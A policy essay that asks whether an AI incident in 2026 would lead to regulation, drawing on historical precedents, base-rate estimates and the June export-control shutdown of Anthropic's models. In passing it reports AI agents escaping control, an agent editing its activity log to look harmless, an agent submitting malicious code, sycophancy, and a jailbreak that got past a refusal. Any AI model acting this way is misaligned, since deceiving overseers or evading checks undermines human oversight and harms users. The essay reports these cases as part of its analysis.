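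By September, Congress was talking about AI much more than it was legislating. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's handling of the breach, which he called "reckless". He sent the company 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October, as Solender and Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026). The incidents were only part of the pressure, since Hawley's letter cited both the breach and recent warnings by Anthropic researchers that AI could kill everyone. Days later Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, mentioned both developers losing control of their agents and the alarm of experts in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

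No Senate leader had set a date for a vote on any of the bills from Hawley, John Kennedy or Bernie Sanders (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The proposals then became much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main ones on 4 December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest, with no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a firm releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one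 Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast a firm's models gain capability.

None of the three proposals overrides stronger state laws, whereas the June draft would have overridden a great many of them. This change is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a policy window has opened. But Obernolte, a Republican, has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, so the tougher text has lost the bill a sponsor, and none of the three proposals is law.

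From 21 July to 4 December is 136 days. The same interval, counted from the day of each earlier disaster, gives a rough measure of whether Congress is late:

| Disaster | Day 136 | What the government had done |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 11 August 1979 | The Kemeny Commission was at work and would not report until 30 October |
| 11 September 2001 | 25 January 2002 | The TSA had existed in law for two months; Bush had not yet proposed a department |
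| Deepwater Horizon | 3 September 2010 | The Interior Department had renamed its old bureau; the split was still to come |
| Hugging Face attack | 4 December 2026 | Congress had three major proposals and had passed none |

Only 9/11 had produced a new agency by this point, so Congress is not late compared with the other two cases. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A defender of the precedents can reasonably say that 2026 is going about as expected, although a letter from one subcommittee is a much weaker response than the Kemeny Commission.

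### Remembered because institutions followed

The main objection to this view is selection bias. People remember Three Mile Island, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon as turning points partly because institutions changed afterwards. Disasters that changed nothing rarely appear in essays on how disasters lead to change, so anyone who reasons from the famous cases unintentionally leaves out many counterexamples.

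Laplace's rule of succession shows how much forgotten disasters can change a forecast. The rule gives a starting estimate from very few cases by adding one to the number of successes, adding two to the number of cases, and dividing the first total by the second. The additions stop a forecaster from concluding, after three successes in three tries, that the fourth is certain. For the three precedents, the rule gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 per cent. If three comparable disasters led to nothing and were forgotten, including them lowers the estimate to (3 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 50 per cent.

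Counting all three disasters as successes requires a generous definition. Only 9/11 clearly led to a public body with a new job. If it alone counts, the rule of succession gives a probability of (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 40 per cent.

The three forgotten disasters are invented, so the rule is worth testing on a list compiled for another purpose. AI Impacts catalogued 12 warning signs from nuclear power, fossil fuels, ozone-destroying chemicals, genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and medical research. The table classifies each by the result AI Impacts recorded. "Binding change" means a new law or treaty, stricter official rules, or a government ban or shutdown. "New overseer" means one or more new bodies with legal power to refuse or stop the activity.

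| Warning sign | Recorded result | Binding change | New overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish Chronic Disease Study (1964) | Hearings, lawsuits, review committees at more research hospitals | No | No |
| Willowbrook hepatitis study (1971) | National Research Act of 1974, leading to review boards | Yes | Yes |
| Tuskegee syphilis study (1972) | The same act and boards | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island (1979) | Reinforced safety rules that were already tightening | Yes | No |
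| Ozone hole (1985) | Montreal Protocol of 1987 | Yes | No |
| Chernobyl (1986) | Two treaties; Italy closed its plants | Yes | No |
| Exxon Valdez (1989) | Oil Pollution Act of 1990 | Yes | No |
| Mad cow disease (1995) | National bans on GMOs and a de facto EU moratorium | Yes | No |
| Dolly the cloned sheep (1997) | The same bans and moratorium | Yes | No |
| Fukushima (2011) | Japan shut its reactors, then reopened some; Germany chose to close its own | Yes | No |
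| COVID-19 laboratory-leak hypothesis (2019) | No significant policy change | No | No |
| Extreme weather (various dates) | Unclear effect on policy | No | No |

Binding change followed 9 of the 12, giving 10/14, or 71 per cent. A new overseer followed only 2, giving 3/14, or 21 per cent. The second figure is somewhat too low, because AI Impacts was not tracking agencies. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, and Britain created a Food Standards Agency in 2000 partly because of mad cow disease. Counting both raises the figure to 5/14, or 36 per cent. The list also has a selection problem, because AI Impacts was collecting events that activists had used to press for policies, so a disaster nobody campaigned about had little chance of being included.

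These numbers are crude, and reclassifying one or two events would move them by several points, but the gap between the two columns is wide. After a disaster that people remember, governments usually change the rules, but they set up a new regulator much less often.

Defenders can reasonably reply that the list mixes events that don't belong together. Extreme weather has no single culprit, and the laboratory-leak hypothesis is unproven. If blame drives the response, as the LessWrong writer argues, both should be dropped. Binding change then followed 9 of 10 events, for an estimate of 83 per cent, slightly higher than the three famous cases gave. Trimming a list after seeing which entries hurt the argument is risky, but the reason for trimming predates this count. Trimming helps the claim about regulators much less, raising that estimate only to 42 per cent even with the Japanese and British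 agencies included.

Another reply, based on Kingdon's theory, is to ask whether a solution and the right politics are already in place instead of counting disasters. In late 2026 the solutions exist in draft, and Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. That is a better position than Thornberry's bill was in before 9/11. But once a policy window has closed, an analyst can nearly always find something that was missing, so the theory helps a forecaster only if they judge the politics beforehand. That is hard here, because Trump would have to sign any bill and ruled out mandatory licensing as recently as June.

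Birkland's two years would end in July 2028. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it and Trump signed it in January 2027, its regulator would only be starting full work that month.

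## The view that an AI disaster may change little

COVID-19 is the hardest case for anyone who expects a disaster to bring regulation. According to The Express Tribune's *WHO says all Covid origin theories still open*, the World Health Organization (WHO) puts the death toll at about 20 million. The three American disasters killed roughly 3,000 people combined. A laboratory accident may have started the pandemic, yet the rules on the riskiest laboratory work took years to change. People who doubt that an AI disaster would change much therefore often cite COVID-19.

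### COVID-19 and risky virus research

The work in dispute is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They do it to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines. The first known COVID-19 cases appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019, and scientists there had used American money to manipulate bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes the disease.

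Nobody has settled where that virus came from. A WHO panel of 27 experts reported in June 2025 that the available evidence supports a jump from animals to people, according to Global News. But the panel never received much of the information it needed, so WHO (2025) kept the laboratory hypothesis open. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) treats a laboratory origin as fact.

In May 2024 the White House extended special reviews to more pathogen experiments. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) traces the new rules to the pandemic and notes that they were narrower than a proposal from the year before. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy, but the order's deadlines passed with nothing published. That September the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's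 medical research, was still paying for risky work.

The current policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, defined as work on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, and that could seriously harm society. Research that only might meet this definition first needs a favourable review by an independent panel. Scientists who discover that their work is banned must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, or they can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition.

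The 2026 ban on gain-of-function research weakens the sceptics' favourite example. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt frontier AI development because they expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In August 2025 they wrote in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that gain-of-function research was continuing "largely unfettered" worldwide, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The ban also changes the count in AI Impacts' 2023 catalogue of warning signs, which recorded no significant policy change after the laboratory-leak hypothesis. With the ban included, binding change followed 10 of the 12 events, and the rule of succession puts the chance of such change after another event at 79 per cent instead of 71.

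The example still gives some support to the view that a disaster may change little. The ban came about six and a half years after the first cases, so a study using Birkland's two-year period would have recorded no effect. It stops only federally funded research, and according to a footnote, stopping the rest will need a new statute. Institutions that take federal money must report such work each year when someone else funds it, but the policy only "strongly" encourages them to prevent it. The review panel only advises the funding agencies, so it does not count as a new overseer. Because the executive branch made the policy alone, a later president can replace it as easily as this one replaced the 2024 rules.

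Nobody yet knows how strict the US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research will be in practice. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks agencies could apply it too loosely or too strictly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology fears it will weaken the country's defences against outbreaks, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November 2026 to tell research institutions how to comply, and the institutions until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

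### Sputnik, or a shock that speeds things up

People who want AI regulated worry that a disaster could change little, or that it could change a great deal in the wrong direction.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It hurt nobody, and an American admiral dismissed it as a lump of iron. Americans already knew about the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs, and news of a long-range missile test that August had caused little alarm. Sputnik frightened them because a rocket that could lift a satellite might also carry a warhead to the United States. Within a year Congress responded with the National Defense Education Act, which put roughly a billion dollars into education, and by 1959 it had tripled the budget of the National Science Foundation.

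Sputnik also led to a new agency. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July 1958, 298 days after the launch. The separate safety bureau that followed Deepwater Horizon took longer to create. But NASA's job was to get the country into space faster, and it restrained nobody, so a forecaster who only counted new agencies would wrongly score Sputnik as a success.

A frontier AI incident could work the same way if people took it as proof of what the technology can do. The Hugging Face attack could be read like that. The company's head admired the attack's autonomy, and his staff had turned to a Chinese model after Anthropic's models refused to help, so someone could easily conclude that American firms should loosen their guardrails.

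The pressure to move fast would probably be stronger if a hostile state used AI to bring down a power grid. Most of the anger would go to the attacker, and governments would buy AI for their own defence. Fear of AI-enabled biological attacks is already having a similar but milder effect. The Trump administration is reviving biosecurity work after earlier deep cuts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. Better defences are worth having, but they do not slow or constrain the firms that build the models.

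Sputnik led to the spending because it made a rival's lead visible. A startling success by a Chinese laboratory would also show a rival's lead, but an American firm losing control of its own agents would not. Rivalry also doesn't always lead to a race. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, as The Option Space points out, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year, and broader treaties built on both. The two governments faced a common danger in that crisis.

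The closest thing to Sputnik in 2026 was probably Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos in April, which had mixed effects. It led to voluntary early access and temporary export controls, which are hardly strict regulation but also differ from Congress's response to Sputnik in 1958.

### Conditions for a response

The Option Space also compared four shocks to see when such events lead to international agreements: Three Mile Island, the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, the discovery of the ozone hole and COVID-19. It chose cases that are well documented, that people often cite in debates about AI, and that differ in how much cooperation followed. It concluded that agreements are more likely when five conditions are already in place:

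1. An established institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The main governments have political reasons to cooperate.
5. Somebody has a workable solution ready.

The ozone hole met all five conditions. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, had proposed in 1974 that common industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and industry lobbying delayed regulation for about a decade. By the time scientists reported the hole in 1985, the UN's environment programme had done the preparatory work for a treaty and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. The Reagan administration, which usually opposed regulation, then backed a strong agreement. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

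COVID-19 met fewer of these conditions. The WHO already existed and the harm spread worldwide, but governments disputed the cause, and tension between the United States and China worsened the dispute. WHO members took more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

Four cases are too few to establish five conditions. The study drew its list from the same events it uses to illustrate the list, and another analyst could have drawn a different one. The Option Space itself says that the conditions overlap and offers them as a rough map. Fukushima, which it mentions in passing, is a useful check. That accident had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, the same international agency was already in place, and the source of the radiation was clear. Chernobyl led to two treaties within months,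 but Fukushima led only to a non-binding action plan, so an institution and a clear cause were not enough to produce a treaty.

The conclusion also depends on which outcome is measured. Three Mile Island counts as a failure in this comparison because it produced no treaty, although it changed American reactor regulation for decades. After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators formed an association to inspect one another's plants, and they modelled it on the institute that American utilities had set up in 1979 after Three Mile Island. An incident that seems to have changed little can still shape the response to a later one.

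Still, the list gives little reason to hope that an AI incident would lead quickly to a treaty. No international body for AI combines technical expertise with the authority to convene rival governments. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a harmless shock of this kind, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The release helped produce AI safety institutes in several countries, but the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023 ended in a non-binding declaration.

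People who want AI development halted need a response that restrains developers, which not every treaty would do. To prompt that response, an incident would have to come early enough for governments to act, arrive suddenly, surprise people who thought they understood AI, and turn them against building more of it. Each of the usual scenarios seems to fail at least one of these conditions. A pandemic started with AI's help would be sudden and terrifying, but governments would be overwhelmed and would want AI to help design the vaccine. A military success with AI would attract investment. Cyberattacks on pipelines and power stations have happened often enough that another might surprise nobody unless it did far more damage.

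### The argument that there may be no second chance

Yudkowsky and Soares's deeper objection to waiting for a disaster is that developers do not know how to learn from one. They compare AI firms with NASA. After a fire killed Apollo 1's three crew members in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and built a safer spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. Their example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of users suffering psychosis or killing themselves.

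Anthropic's work on its own incidents only partly fits this picture. The company's reruns of the Mythos 5 attack are closer to an accident investigation than to a patch. But "biased reasoning" and recklessness describe how the model behaved, much as "operator error" describes what happened at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission went on to investigate what caused the operators' errors, and nobody has a comparably full explanation of what causes a neural network's behavior.

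Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to warnings. The first models that tried to escape did so rarely and in contrived tests, so they seemed harmless. They expect later, more skillful attempts to seem like old news. Near misses make this worse because people can draw opposite conclusions from them. In the British test, a human maintainer refused to approve an agent's malicious code. People could see this as a narrow escape or as proof that ordinary checks work.

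The most important claim in *If Anyone Builds It* is that "superintelligences don't give warning shots." An AI capable of overpowering humanity, the book argues, would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people time to shut it down. So any disaster that leaves people able to respond would come from a weaker system, and the developers could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a pathogen, the developers might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

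The argument depends on how dangerous abilities arrive. If they arrive abruptly, or if a capable system hides its intentions until it can win, there may be no second chance. If they arrive unevenly, some systems will probably act too early and get caught. In the British test, an agent edited the record of its past activity to look harmless and was caught, but this tells us little, since we would expect weak systems to fail visibly on either account. The 2026 incidents don't settle the question, but they do count against the claim that the world dismisses every warning. Yudkowsky and Soares made that claim before Congress was considering three serious bills.

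Yudkowsky and Soares think even a minor AI catastrophe could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in several governments had prepared for it. Their precedent is 9/11, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, a country largely unconnected with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say much the same, and add that hoping for a disaster is callous and lazy. They think an incident moves people only if they already have some idea of what it would mean, so persuasion has to come first. This is close to Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready. The two camps disagree about how much a disaster would achieve, but neither gives a good reason to wait for one.

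### Explaining Three Mile Island

Anyone who thinks an AI disaster would change little has to explain why Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, changed so much.

The usual reply to the Three Mile Island comparison is that nuclear power was already losing its economic support in 1979. Investment in AI is still growing, so its backers would have the money and the motive to resist change.

This reply explains the end of American reactor construction fairly well. France, in the middle of a large state-backed building programme, sent observers to Pennsylvania and then completed dozens of reactors in the 1980s. Sweden, where nuclear power was already contentious, held a referendum in 1980 and decided to phase it out. The accident's effects differed greatly depending on how much support the industry already had.

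The nuclear industry's economic weakness does much less to explain the regulation that followed Three Mile Island. Changes in operator training and emergency planning spread to nuclear authorities around the world, including those of countries that kept building reactors. The oil industry was in no danger of collapse in 1989 or 2010, yet the Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon spills both brought stricter rules. Drilling in the Gulf resumed, but under tighter requirements. If economic weakness made regulation easy, a ban on gain-of-function research should have come soon after the pandemic, since few laboratories do it and no major industry depends on it. The dispute over the virus's origin seems a better explanation for the delay, because no one was as clearly to blame as the utility that ran Three Mile Island.

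If this is right, the AI boom would do more to protect the firms from the fate of the reactor builders than from new rules. But these cases are few, and someone could pick others. The industry's strength may also affect how strict the rules are, not just whether there are any.

Another serious AI incident while investment is still rising would help show whether regulation is driven by public alarm or by the industry's loss of economic support. If alarm drives it, Congress should pass something binding within a couple of years, and the strictest measures should follow the incidents that frightened people most. If loss of economic support does, the bills should stall until investors lose confidence, and then move even without a new incident. The months since July 2026 slightly favour alarm, because the proposals in Congress became tougher while the industry was still growing. But there was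 also an election in that period, and none of the bills is law. An incident in the middle of a slump would be the least informative, because both causes would be at work at once, as in 1979.

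## The view that the state would take far more control

Utilities went on owning reactors after Three Mile Island, airlines kept their aircraft after 9/11, and oil companies still drill in the Gulf of Mexico. The debate over whether an AI disaster would bring regulation is mostly about how strict the rules on private AI companies would become. Some forecasters think this range of outcomes is too narrow. They argue that if AI turns out to decide wars, no government will leave it with private companies under any rules, which would make the atomic bomb a better precedent than a reactor accident.

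Only one of the three disasters led to a government takeover: after 9/11, Congress moved airport screening from the airlines' contractors to federal employees. But screening is a single security task, and the airlines kept the rest of their business. The new Department of Homeland Security mostly regrouped offices the government already ran.

### The atom, 1946 to 1954

President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. It moved the wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Congress gave the Commission a near-monopoly, then relaxed it in a second Act in 1954.

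| | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) | The government owned all of it | The government still owned it, but licensed firms could use it |
| Reactors and production plants | The Commission owned all but small research facilities | Firms could build and own reactors under licence |
| Information | Secret unless the Commission released it | Still secret by default, but firms could get access |
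| Patents | None for inventions useful only in weapons or in making fissile material | Allowed for civilian uses |
| Other countries | No exchange on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards | Cooperation under formal agreements |

The 1946 Act had an unusual secrecy rule. Officials usually decide to classify a document after it is written, but the Act made data on weapons, on making fissile material and on using it for power secret from the start, whoever produced them. Anyone who passed on such data to harm the United States could face the death penalty. An equivalent law for AI would give the government ownership of the most capable models and the computing clusters that train them, and would make research on training methods secret by default.

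Even then, private organisations did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford under contract, Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory.

By 1954 the Soviet Union had the bomb, so the monopoly protected less than it once had. Britain and the Soviet Union were developing nuclear power, and American companies wanted to do the same. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the new Act on 30 August 1954. It let firms own reactors, but they could not own the fuel until Congress changed the law again in 1964. It also made the Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating the new industry, the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in the 1970s by creating the NRC. The private industry that had the accident at Three Mile Island therefore existed only because the state had given up some of its control.

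The government took ownership of nuclear technology in 1946 clearly in part for its military value, but also because it already owned nearly everything. It had spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and there was no commercial nuclear industry, so the Atomic Energy Act took very little from anyone. Taking over AI companies would mean taking far more private property. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. A president probably couldn't act alone. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no legal power to do it.

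### Why leaders might see a rival power

The strongest reason to expect drastic action anyway is that leaders may feel personally threatened. Reactor accidents and oil spills mostly hurt other people, so a politician can wait for one and then respond to public anger. An AI that nobody could control might kill the politicians too. Supporters of this view argue that leaders who believed this would treat AI as they treat a hostile power, without needing a catastrophe to convince them. They cite the atomic bomb, whose importance governments grasped before anyone had tested one. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed abolishing it.

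President Franklin Roosevelt did act before any detonation, but he acted to build the bomb. The 1946 proposals failed because Washington wanted inspections in place before it gave up its weapons and Moscow wanted the weapons gone first. Fear of a rival can make a government act quickly, but it can lead the government to acquire a dangerous technology at least as easily as to restrain it. The argument also assumes that officials will reach this belief by reasoning about a danger they have never seen, and most people seem to need something more vivid to be convinced.

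The best-known security argument for this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state close to a decisive lead in AI would face sabotage, from cyberattacks on its training runs up to strikes on its data centres, because its rivals could not risk losing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and to protect model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

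However, Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that a conspicuous national programme would provoke rival states to sabotage it. They therefore support strong state control over chips and the security of model weights, but would leave the firms in private hands. Someone could accept all their premises about military value and still have no particular reason to expect a repeat of the 1946 nationalisation of atomic energy.

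Leaders might also see the companies themselves as a threat. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, that dispute introduced the public to a question specialists had already been discussing, which is what would make a government decide that a laboratory is too important to stay private.

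By June some executives were also asking whether the state would take control. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, said he had been telling technology bosses for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026). But Karp was partly complaining about firms that blame AI for layoffs, and that week Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take equity in AI companies. This pressure comes from anger about jobs and wealth, so it could grow without any incident. Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control or public ownership. He is right that such calls are common, so they are weak evidence that a takeover is near.

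### The 18 days in June

The government's actions in June 2026 are better evidence than anybody's predictions. On 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). He told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and gave the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The whole arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or any other requirement for permission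 before release.

Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the same administration required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was its new model for general use, and Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safety filters that it offered to selected users. The rule applied wherever the person was and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m., it withdrew both models from everyone.

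The two sides still disagree about the reason. Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took this to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the technique could help make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company also said it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details, according to Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA. Rostoum reports that Fable 5 refused to review deliberately flawed code for security problems, and that the researchers then asked it to fix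 the code. If that is all they did, the danger was small, but the government has not published its evidence.

The government used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's export-control bureau tell a single company, immediately and without public consultation, that a particular transaction needs a licence. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

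The letter's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals in general. The larger problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it, since a customer abroad sends a question and gets text back but never receives the weights. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but the bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count.

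Commerce's best reply is that people could copy a model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that export rules already allow a similar risk with finished software, which people can sometimes reverse-engineer. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think the existing law covered it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that a decision of this importance needs clear authority from Congress.

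On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the remaining controls. At the same time, perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, to set up research teams dedicated to keeping its models in line with the government's priorities, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. These promises go only a little beyond what Trump had invited firms to do on 2 June. Anthropic had already been taking part, since both American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch.

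OpenAI's delay was milder. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI opened the model to only about 20 companies, each approved by the government. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff that it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. The arrangement was probably not fully voluntary, because a request is hard to refuse when the government has just switched off a competitor's product.

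Rozenshtein has since argued that export controls already work as a de facto kill switch for frontier models, with serious due-process problems, as Klonick reports. His earlier article describes those problems. Commerce applied no published standard, the technical facts were in dispute, and the government was already in a legal fight with the company. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) calls for written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, fixed deadlines and an appeal. It warns that firms may stop disclosing weaknesses if disclosure leads to losing their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called days earlier for a government power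 to block dangerous models, provided it was based on outside assessment and protected against political favouritism.

### Were the June controls beyond the precedents?

Rasser calls the June order the most restrictive action in the history of American AI policy, but temporary halts are normal after disasters. On 9/11 the Federal Aviation Administration ordered all civilian aircraft to land, and commercial flights did not resume for two days. After Three Mile Island the NRC kept the plant's undamaged reactor closed until 1985, and the 2010 pause in deepwater drilling lasted months. The June order's 18 days were short compared with the reactor closure and the drilling pause, and none of these halts led to government ownership.

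In June, officials switched off a leading model over a disputed jailbreak. Nobody had reported any harm, and the government acted on a demonstration that a competitor had brought to a cabinet secretary. Officials would presumably do much more after a real attack. This is the best argument in the 2026 record for the view that the state would take far more control, but it supports a forecast of sudden, forceful interventions better than a forecast of state ownership.

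Since June the administration has mostly moved the other way. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reports that Trump met AI executives in late September and favoured self-regulation over government rules. The executives signed a voluntary accord. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

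Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter, but the task force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead, much as NASA's was after Sputnik. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days, which would be until 1 February 2027, to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Its demand for outside safety auditors carries some weight, but auditing would leave companies under their owners' control.

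On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle" AI. This wording appears in a Bloomberg report, Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), and in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would make the sentence mainly about international rules. Two of the three reports support "robust", and all three include the words about control.

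But Trump's words are an imperfect guide to what the government does. Ten days after he signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing, his Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. In the days before the Shenzhen speech, the department also moved to require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get licences before giving customers advanced American chips. The administration seems to dislike standing rules for AI firms but to be comfortable using security powers case by case. Still, it has not taken over a company, and investors don't appear to expect it to, since Anthropic listed its shares in a record $81.3 billion offering in the week of the speech.

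### What an incident would have to show

For this view to be right, an incident would have to convince leaders that private ownership itself was the danger, and harm alone would not do that. If a firm caused a terrible accident by cutting corners, stricter rules would be an obvious remedy, as they were for reactors after Three Mile Island and rigs after Deepwater Horizon.

The theft of a model comes closer. Suppose a hostile state copied the weights of a frontier model from a company that had passed every security audit, then used the model to cripple American military networks. That would show both that the model had decisive military value and that a private company following the rules could not keep it secure. Even then, the government could follow the 9/11 precedent and take over only the guarding of weights, as it took over airport checkpoints, leaving the companies to run their business.

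Full state ownership would make more sense if leaders also believed they could keep the capability to themselves. That was plausible for nuclear weapons in 1946, because making fissile material took enormous plants, but the belief lasted only until the Soviet test of 1949. If an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier could do the same damage, the government would gain little by seizing the leading laboratories. Congress would probably also have to approve and fund the takeover.

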